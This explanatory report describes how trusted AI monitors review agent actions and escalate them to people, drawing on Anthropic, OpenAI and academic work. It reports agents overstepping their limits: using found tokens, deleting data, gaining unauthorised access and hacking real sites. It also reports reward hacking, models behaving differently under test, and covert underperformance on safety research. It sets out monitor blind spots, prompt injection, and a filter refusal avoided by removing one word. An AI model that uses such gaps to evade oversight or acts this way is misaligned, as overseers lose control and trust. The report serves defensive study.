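# Trusted-Model Monitoring and Human Escalation in Pilot Deployments of AI Agents

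## How a monitored pilot works

In a monitored pilot, a second AI model, the *monitor*, reads an AI agent's actions and sends cases it judges suspicious to people. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A *pilot* is a deployment that its operator limits to certain users, tasks or permissions, partly to learn whether a wider one is safe. Operators usually want the monitor to be a *trusted model*, meaning one they are willing to rely on, typically because it is weaker than the agent and they understand it better. The arrangement comes from AI control, which *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes as a field of research on how to deploy an agent safely even if the agent tries to cause harm.

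OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor agents that work inside their own companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identified no other company that had published information about checking its agents' work afterwards. Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, according to Tech Policy Press. The public evidence therefore comes largely from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own systems.

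### Why an agent might act dangerously

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes the monitor in the company's coding tool, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

One problem is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal and works towards it but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a password it found, or delete something that was in the way. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted changes to a live database. Such actions are hard to spot because they have no hostile reasoning behind them and look like ordinary problem-solving.

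An agent can also make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach, such as treating a database that other people depend on as a test copy.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool. When the agent reads them, they divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.

The remaining cause is that the agent has a goal of its own, which is what researchers usually mean when they call a model misaligned. In March the engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice, although the company tests every model for it before release. That statement now needs qualifying, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a September assessment, Anthropic judged the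 models' actions misaligned but found that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given, and had in some cases tried to end the task. On that account, no separate goal appeared, so the incidents fit the March list awkwardly. The closest match is probably overeagerness carried to a harmful extreme.

A monitor has to judge whether the action should go ahead, but it does not have to identify the cause, because blocking a mass deletion protects the data whatever led to it.

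### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers cannot yet fully explain an agent's behaviour even in hindsight, which makes it hard to predict where it will go wrong. A month after it first disclosed the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic still listed basic questions as open, including how far the models had realised that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. To find out, the company was rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and inspecting their internal states.

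That leaves observation, which has its own limits in a test. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so nobody knows to test for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports this. Limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and the company then paused that use. OpenAI concluded that tests need to be combined with a limited, monitored deployment that the company can pause or reverse.

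Tests are also less reliable when the model can recognise them. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which reproduces the press release for that expert report. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats data from monitored pilot use as its main answer to this problem and calls such data inherently immune to it. "Immune" is a little strong, because a model can also mistake real surroundings for a test, as may have happened in the cybersecurity incidents. Still, a pilot records what the agent did in real work, which a staged scenario cannot do.

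A pilot keeps the damage small when its users and tasks bring out harmful behaviour. But according to the same report, pilot use is less varied and less hostile than a good set of tests, so it may never bring out behaviour that depends on strange or extreme conditions. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to introduce bugs into code under particular conditions. Its pre-release audit missed the problem. Its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, but the company says its ordinary internal work would not have triggered that behaviour.

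### The path of one action

In an example lightly adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

The system first checks the proposal against fixed rules, which involve no judgement by a model. Coding agents generally work in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where they can do routine things freely. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the monitor reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include blocked network requests, edits to files outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Everything else runs without review. The share of an agent's activity that reaches a monitor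 is called *coverage*. Deleting branches on a shared server affects things well outside the sandbox, so this command would go to the monitor.

The monitor receives the proposed command and some or all of the *transcript*, which records the user's instructions, the agent's actions, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Some monitors return a yes-or-no judgement. Others return a suspicion score, and the system flags any action that scores above a *threshold* the operator sets.

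If the monitor allows the command, the command runs and the agent continues. If the monitor blocks it, the branches are not deleted. Blocking would be right here because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent usually receives the reason for the block and can then try something safer, such as listing the branches it identifies as old and leaving the deletion to the user.

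An agent that is blocked repeatedly may be working towards something the user would not want, so systems pause it. Anthropic pauses the session after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, and asks the user what to do. If there is no user to ask, the process ends.

In a pilot of the kind described here, *escalation* means passing a flagged case to a person who decides what to do. That person may be the user or a member of a review team. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation more strictly, because the agent's work stays suspended until an answer arrives, but also more broadly, because the answer may come from a person, an agent with more authority or an outside procedure.

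*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) follows 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they ran without review. The monitor examined the other 720, approved 713 and blocked seven. The agent continued by a safer path after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If people had approved every such request by hand, they would have been interrupted 720 times. According to the paper, the proportions depend heavily on the kind of work and on how the operator sets up the sandbox. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

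The person's next step depends on the stakes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is to page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes sense for rare, serious alarms, but it requires someone to be free to investigate. The *audit budget* is the number of cases, or hours of work, that human reviewers can handle in a given period. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic were reading about 50 session records a week.

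### Blocking and after-the-fact monitoring

The branch deletion went through *blocking monitoring*, which checks an action before the agent carries it out and can stop it. In *after-the-fact monitoring*, also called offline monitoring, the monitor checks transcripts after the agent has acted.

Only blocking an action can prevent the harm it does directly. This matters most when nobody can undo the result, such as after an agent sends a secret to an outside server. In March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Faster detection would have shortened the exposure, but a monitor that read the transcript afterwards could not have prevented it.

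Blocking takes time and costs money. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* notes that with monitors of this kind, the agent has to wait for each check and every check uses computing power. A false alarm also stops legitimate work, at least until the agent finds another way. A blocking monitor must decide based on what has happened so far, and OpenAI found that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. Actions inside the sandbox may never reach the monitor. For these reasons, Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their system to stop a model that strategically hides its intent.

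After-the-fact monitoring doesn't delay the agent and can cover a whole session, including how it ended. It can also work from samples, which makes it cheaper. In the system that Anthropic described in April, one monitor read a 25% sample of the actions from the most common agent tools, and only 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. Coverage of that other traffic was thin, but the 25% sample covered most of the activity from the common tools, because most sessions contain many actions and the monitor sees what led up to each one it samples.

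This kind of monitoring prevents further incidents or stops the current one from growing. Once Anthropic's staff confirm a problem, they may reverse its effects, search for similar actions elsewhere, add a safeguard against a repeat, and change how the company trains later models. Anthropic describes its after-the-fact monitoring as a significant defence against threats it can recover from. An operator that relies on this method alone therefore assumes that it can repair the damage from the first harmful action.

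Before the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the incidents, it built a monitor that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Over the same weeks, it extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of the internal agent use that had lacked it. Real-time and after-the-fact monitoring cover different risks, and a company with enough computing power will want both.

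Some designs fall in between. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads a long session as it unfolds and can pause it partway, which may be too late to stop one action but can prevent those that would have followed. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its research workloads takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models themselves use, with wide variation between workloads. That system combines several layers of checks, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing power blocking alone would take.

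### An invented example

In this hypothetical pilot, a company gives an agent to a limited group of users for eight weeks. Each week the monitor checks 100,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 83% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, and a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged action.

The two percentages match results that Anthropic published for auto mode, where the monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A sample of 52 is small, and the match shows only that the example's percentages are plausible. The number of harmful actions in the example is made up.

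Of the 20 harmful actions, 83% comes to 16.6, or about 17. Of the 99,980 harmless ones, 0.4% comes to almost exactly 400. An average week then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | about 17 | about 3 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,580 | 99,980 |
| All checked actions | about 417 | about 99,583 | 100,000 |

The standard measures of a monitor are ratios between numbers in this table. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. *Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 83%, and the *miss rate* is one minus recall, or 17%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, here 0.4%.

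*Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. People often confuse it with recall because both have the 17 correctly flagged actions as the numerator. The denominator is all the harmful actions (the top row) for recall, and everything the monitor flagged (the left-hand column of figures) for precision.

The table counts only actions that reached the monitor, so it omits anything the agent did outside the monitor's coverage. The operator of a real pilot also couldn't fill in every cell. Reviewers can sort the flagged actions into harmful and harmless, but the three harmful actions that the monitor missed are unlabeled among nearly 100,000 others. To estimate how many harmful actions were missed, operators use *seeded test cases*, which are harmful transcripts or actions that they create and feed to the system to see whether it catches them. GovAI calls these synthetic attacks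 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use them to assess their after-the-fact monitoring.

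## How the monitor decides on an action

Anthropic has described one monitor in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. The monitor is part of *auto mode*, a setting in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant prompts and no checks. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to *Permission modes*, the tool's current documentation.

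### Which actions reach the monitor

Fixed rules settle most actions without involving the monitor. A built-in allow-list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file readers and text search. Users can add commands they always want to allow. Edits to files inside the project folder are also allowed, because the user can inspect them afterwards in the project's version history. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, edits outside the project and tasks the agent hands to a second agent.

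Many users had set rules that allowed every shell command, or any Python script, for convenience. Under those rules, the commands most capable of causing damage would have run without reaching the monitor. Auto mode therefore suspends these broad rules and keeps only narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

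A bad project edit can do harm before anyone has had a chance to look at it, because it can change what an automated system does the next time it runs. Letting project edits through assumes this won't happen. According to the current documentation, the monitor addresses part of this risk at a later step, by blocking the agent's attempts to commit or publish a change that would send secrets outside the project when run.

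### What the monitor reads

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Auto mode removes the agent's own prose and the results that its tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the monitor might accept that claim. Tool results are also removed because they are the main route for prompt injections. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the monitor doesn't see the file, but it does see the command that would send them, which nothing in the user's request justifies.

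The engineers tried several combinations and settled on showing the monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the monitor also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. The engineers suspect that a shorter record is easier for the monitor to follow and gives the agent fewer chances to influence its judgement. When the monitor read only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

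The drawback is that the monitor often cannot determine where a detail in a proposed action came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. The monitor also cannot see the agent's reasoning, which might reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's written reasoning as a complementary way to detect such intentions.

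In the version described in Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes to the code before a command that would discard them, and gives the monitor the result, which it would otherwise lack. Another fix covers commands that delete a folder using a variable (a placeholder for the folder's name). If the monitor cannot determine which folder the variable stands for, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder. Neither fix exposes the monitor to the agent's arguments or to text from outside.

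The agent still reads the tool results, so it can fall for an injection. A separate check scans each result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. To succeed, an injection has to get past that scan and then make the agent issue a command that the monitor accepts as both safe and in line with the user's request.

### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The monitor follows fixed instructions with three parts that the operator can edit: what counts as the trusted environment, what to block, and which exceptions to make. In March, Anthropic supplied more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security (such as by turning off logs), running code from untrusted sources, searching for passwords, and bypassing review on shared systems.

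Under its instructions, the monitor must judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor judges the script's contents. It treats chained commands as one action.

The monitor checks an action against the block rules and then looks for an exception, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the request to clean up old branches did not authorise the deletion. The monitor also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

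According to the current documentation, a user's approval must be specific to lift a block. For example, a force push overwrites the history of a shared branch, so the user has to name the branch when approving one. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough. One approval normally covers one action, and some blocks remain even if the user approves the action.

Prohibitions need less precision. If the user says "don't push", the monitor blocks every push until the user withdraws the instruction. If the user says to wait for a review, the agent cannot decide for itself that the review has happened. But the monitor finds these instructions by rereading the transcript at each check, so a prohibition can be lost in a long session, when Claude Code may condense earlier messages to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

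### A fast filter and a slower second look

The monitor can apply these instructions in two passes. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the material and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction changes between the passes, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation from reading the transcript.

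Anthropic measured both passes on three sets of actions in March:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reviews only the actions the filter flagged, so it can release an action but cannot catch one the filter let through. Adding it can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate. The filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the second pass upheld about 89% of those, for an overall recall of 83%.

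In the invented pilot, where the monitor checks 100,000 actions a week, the filter would flag about 8,500 of the harmless ones and 19 of the 20 harmful ones. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 1,400 hours to review a week's flags. The second pass clears about 8,100 of the harmless actions and two of the harmful ones, leaving about 400 harmless and 17 harmful actions flagged. Removing that many false alarms is worth missing two more harmful actions a week if the harm is repairable, but not if either action could be a disaster.

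The second pass wrongly released about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it, compared with 4% of the data leaks. The leaks were probably easier to judge because sending private data to an unknown address breaks a rule outright. Judging the overeager actions more often required knowing what the user had agreed to. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out any that went unnoticed.

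In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the monitor took this as permission for a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that as general approval. It found something that resembled permission without checking whether it covered everything the action would affect. This may also be why the monitor misses more when it reasons, since a filter that blocks when in doubt stops before it can find an excuse for the action.

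The engineers tried to correct the problem by rewording the instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. The stricter wording about approvals in the current documentation addresses the same weakness. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the monitor may also miss a risky action because it doesn't know enough about the user's systems, a problem that rules about consent would not fix.

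The March error rates are for an earlier version of the monitor. That version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also added many rules and loosened at least one. In March, the monitor blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. By default, it now allows this for the project the agent is working on, as long as the contents pass the other rules.

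### What happens after a block

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal in place of the command's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the agent now learns only which rule the action matched. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer way on its own or asks the user for permission.

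This makes false alarms much less disruptive than if each one ended the session, since most lead to only a single retry. It also means a person reviews far fewer cases in auto mode than in the invented pilot, where every flagged action goes to a reviewer. If the retry succeeds, the user may never look at the original block, although Claude Code lists it.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

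At a false positive rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would build up after about 5,000 checked actions, so a very long session could reach the twenty-block limit through ordinary error. But if false blocks fell at random, the chance that any given three consecutive checks would all produce one would be 0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004, or about one in 16 million. A run of three therefore almost always has a common cause. The agent may keep trying to do something the user wouldn't want, or the monitor may lack a fact about the user's systems and so block the same legitimate step each time. Anthropic's documentation describes missing context as the usual explanation.

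In March, a session with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, unless the operator has connected a tool that can answer permission requests. An operator who relies on repeated blocks to bring in a person has to connect such a tool for unattended sessions.

Sometimes the monitor returns no verdict, perhaps because a separate safety check refuses its request or its answer is unreadable. Claude Code then blocks the action, so a broken monitor stops work instead of letting every action through. Engineers call this failing closed.

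### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI puts more steps between the first suspicion and a human response. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as four numbered layers, followed by that response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a reviewing model, layer 2 is an investigating agent, and layer 3 is automated investigation.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained to read the monitored model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes as it works, instead of text. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model because the model has already computed those numbers, while a separate monitor about as capable as the monitored model could double it. Probes can detect fairly specific behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward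 hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, which means earning credit for a task by cheating. The company, which studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

Auto mode's fast filter similarly clears most activity using little compute, but it evaluates the agent's commands rather than its hidden states. A probe needs access to those hidden states, which OpenAI has for its own models but a company that rents an agent over the internet generally lacks. A probe also gives little indication of what the agent was doing or why, so flagged cases need a separate investigation.

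An investigating agent could, in principle, find facts that auto mode's monitor lacks. For example, it could look up who started the unexplained job "abc123" and whether the monitored agent had seen that job in a list. Investigating takes time, so it suits actions that have already run or that the system can hold for a while, but it would be awkward for a check that has to finish before every command.

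Extra layers reduce false alarms, but they can also miss real cases. If each layer receives only what the previous one passed on, the overall recall is the product of the layers' recalls. Four layers that each kept 95% of the harmful cases they received would together keep about 81%. Later layers cannot recover a case that the first one filtered out, so the operator also has to examine activity that raised no alarm. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits its current internal traffic.

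### Letting rules choose what the model checks

In auto mode, rules exempt actions that look safe and the monitor checks the rest. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, went further and used rules to pick out the few actions worth checking. A model audits those actions before they run, and everything else goes ahead unaudited. Some rules match a feature of a single action, such as its type or the words in a command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then trying to send something out.

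The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with one rule, which sent every action that could change something or send information out to the auditor. Over five rounds, a model revised the rules and the auditor's instructions together, using examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless runs that it had flagged. (A run is one attempt at a task.) The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

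J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs that the system flags, FPR is the share of harmless runs that it flags, C is the average cost of audits per run, and C₀ is that cost under the starting rule. The weight of 0.1 means that cutting the audit cost from C₀ to zero would be worth a drop of at most ten percentage points in TPR.

They then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of older models doing office work, 81 of which were harmful:

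| | Audits per run | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model audits every action | 8.15 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Starting rule | 6.64 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Revised rules | 2.33 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

Compared with auditing everything, the revised rules cut the number of audits by 71% and flagged 59 harmful runs instead of 66. The starting rule used nearly three times as many audits as the revised rules and caught half as many harmful runs, so the choice of actions and the auditor's instructions mattered more than the number of audits.

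Auditing everything caught ten harmful runs that the revised system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the logs recorded by page element number rather than button text, so no rule could have identified what the agent was clicking. In the other five runs, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

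The 72.8% detection rate includes detections that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make. Its provider's safety filter rejected some requests because the transcripts contained harmful material. In one case, a request went through once the researchers removed the word "silently" from the task. They counted each rejection as a flag, which is sensible in a live system, but 14 of the 59 detections came only from rejections. Without the rejections, the system would have caught at least 55.6% of the harmful runs, and auditing every action would have caught at least 64.2%.

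The fall in false alarms is also less certain than it looks. The 5.9% rate means that four of 68 harmless runs were flagged. On Zhang and colleagues' separate validation runs, the revised rules flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, twice as many as the starting rule did.

These percentages are per run, so comparing them directly with auto mode's figures would be misleading. For example, if a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a run with eight checked actions has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag.

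### Judging whole sessions

A monitor that checks only whether the next action is acceptable can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent reads a list of customers' addresses because its task requires it, and an hour later uploads a file of diagnostic data to an outside service. Either action could be legitimate, but here the upload is harmful because the file contains the addresses. The monitor can detect this only by connecting the two actions.

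Auto mode partly does this, because its monitor reads the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier commands. But it judges one pending action at a time and counts only the actions it blocks, so an action that looked slightly odd but passed doesn't add to the count.

Zhang and colleagues' auditor labels each action benign, suspicious or malicious, and their system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. When the model audited every action, dropping the rule about three suspicious verdicts would have cut detection from 81.5% to 61.7%. The difference is 16 harmful runs in which the auditor labeled no action malicious. The rule added only three false alarms. It did much worse on the validation runs, where it added two correct detections and five false alarms with the revised rules in place, because some harmless runs repeatedly looked suspicious.

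A fixed count also works less well as sessions get longer. Suppose an auditor wrongly labels 2% of harmless actions suspicious and its errors are independent. The chance of three or more errors is about 0.04% in a run of eight actions, which is roughly the average number of audits per run when the model checked everything, but 32% in a session of 100 actions. An operator could raise the count for longer sessions, but then three related steps towards one harmful result might not reach it. It is better for the monitor to read the suspicious actions together and judge whether they belong to the same plan, although monitors tend to become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

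The action-by-action check can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent hands work to another. The second agent, or subagent, receives the first agent's instructions where the user's message would normally be, so whatever the first agent asked for looks like something the user authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handoff, when the monitor can still compare it with what the user said.

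A harmless task can still go wrong if the subagent reads an injection partway through. When the subagent finishes, the monitor reviews all of its work, and if it finds a problem, the first agent receives the report with a security warning. The subagent has already acted by then, so the warning can affect only what the first agent does next.

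## Why the monitor is a weaker model, and what that costs

Operators usually choose a monitor less capable than the agent because a weaker model is less able to pursue a hidden aim, has been in use longer, and costs less to run.

A monitor can be weaker than the model it watches and still be capable, and Anthropic tends to use a model that was recently its best. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, Claude Opus 4.5 monitored its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 monitoring the more capable Mythos Preview by April. In August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026), Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were monitoring Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model.

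### Hidden aims

To protect a misbehaving agent, a monitor would have to recognise the harmful actions, let them through, and still flag enough other cases to pass its operator's tests. If it reasoned in writing, it would also have to keep the plan out of that text. Less capable models are generally worse at this. When Anthropic tried to get Opus 4.5 to scheme, the model was not subtle enough about it.

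General ability only roughly predicts this skill, though. Anthropic gave several models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another model try to extract it over long conversations. None of them kept it reliably, but Opus 4.6, the monitor, did best, while Mythos Preview, the stronger agent it monitored, did about as badly as Opus 4.5. Anthropic could not rule out that a model had underperformed on purpose, but thought it unlikely. An operator who wants a monitor that is bad at secrecy should test for that directly.

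Even where this premise holds, it applies only to deliberate failure. A monitor with no hidden aim can still misread what a user agreed to, and such misreadings explained most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. A weaker model may also be easier to fool. An outside tester found at least one approach that Anthropic's monitor almost never caught.

### A longer record of use

A clean record is meaningful only if people could have noticed trouble. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. As thezvi points out, Anthropic did not notice until a large review afterwards.

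The record also has to come from a similar task. Opus 4.5 built up much of its record by writing code and answering users, and judging another agent's work is a different job. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to assess transcripts in which an agent split a forbidden payment into smaller ones. With transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model refused every time. The researchers think it mistook the request for one to help with money laundering. A chatbot should refuse to help with money laundering, but a model that refuses to assess these transcripts is useless as a monitor for this kind of harm.

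Anthropic also uses the record of an older model as evidence about a newer one. In February, it set three conditions for this: the two models must have had similar training, the older one must not be dramatically less capable, and close study of the older one must have turned up no serious warning signs. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because the jump to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

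These conditions are in tension with the first premise. A monitor much weaker than the agent is less likely to have a hidden aim, but its good record is also weaker evidence about the agent.

### Cost and understanding

A cheaper monitor can check more actions on the same budget. Suppose the company in the invented pilot could afford to run either its existing monitor on every action or a stronger one, four times as expensive, on a random quarter of them. The existing monitor catches about 17 of the 20 harmful actions each week. The stronger one would catch about five, even if it never made a mistake, because the other 15 would go unchecked. The difference would be smaller if the monitor read whole sessions, since one check could then cover many earlier actions.

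In a similar case at Anthropic, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic it sampled at 0.2% (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A more capable monitor reading the same sample would almost certainly have missed them too.

The cheaper monitor in the example loses its advantage if its recall falls below a quarter of the stronger monitor's. That could happen on work that requires expertise the cheaper monitor lacks. Almost any model can recognize a command that deletes a database, but detecting a subtle flaw in a research experiment requires knowledge of what a sound experiment looks like. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect a model covertly doing worse work on safety research.

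An operator can also combine cheap and expensive models. In a 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a simple model scans everything and a more advanced one examines whatever looks suspicious. By February 2026, the company's internal monitoring of coding agents reversed this order. Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of most employees' code edits and commands, producing about 10,000 flags a week. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. The better model therefore made the first judgement, but the weaker one decided which flags to discard, and Anthropic had not tested that filter.

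The February tests also provide little evidence on whether a weaker monitor can follow a stronger agent. Opus 4.5 flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks, and all 37 in a second set. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tool results in the first set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the second. Both are much older than the monitor, so these tests partly measured how well a strong model catches weaker ones.

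In a closer test from April, Anthropic collected 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed an assigned secret side task, and gave them to two versions of a monitor running on the weaker Opus 4.6. One version answered immediately and flagged 70% of the transcripts, while the other reasoned in writing first and flagged 93%. On this evidence, a moderately weaker monitor can catch most of a stronger agent's harmful work if it reasons before answering.

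That result may not last. Anthropic's monitors normally read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so they depend partly on what the agent writes down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Long transcripts

More capable agents work for longer, which gives the monitor more to read. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects a monitor's judgement. They took recorded runs of a task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends, and pays them. They lengthened these runs by inserting irrelevant email and file searches, with the longest exceeding 50,000 tokens.

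Into these they placed one of four violations: a payment to a slightly misspelled address, a payment to the wrong person, a forbidden payment split into parts, or spending from the wrong budget. The violation came at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. Each had a matching version without the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 for suspicion, without seeing the agent's private reasoning. The main measure was the suspicion gap:

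Δ = mean score of malicious transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

A large positive gap means the monitor can tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A gap of zero means it cannot, and a negative gap means it rates the harmless transcripts as more suspicious.

Yang and colleagues report in their summary that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones. In their detailed account of Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the gap between the two sets of scores only shrinks as transcripts get longer, almost disappearing above 50,000 tokens. The evidence that monitors get worse at telling the two apart is therefore clearer than the evidence that they generally rank them backwards. Either would be serious, because no threshold works well when harmful and harmless transcripts get the same scores.

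The design makes it hard to attribute the trouble to length alone. In the transcripts with a misspelled address, inserted material made up about 10% of the tokens in the 20,000–30,000 range but 47% in the next range up. For payments to the wrong person, the share rose from 2% to 47%. The trouble begins at about the length where these transcripts become much more artificial. But the split-payment transcripts contained less than 10% inserted material at almost every length, and Sonnet 4.5's gap collapsed on those too, so inserted material cannot be the whole explanation.

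The monitor's instructions may also have contributed. They told it that unauthorised actions were not suspicious in themselves, and to look for sensitive information leaving the system or some other nefarious use. A monitor that followed them closely could reasonably accept a payment from the wrong budget. Results from one banking task and one developer's older models may not carry over to other agents.

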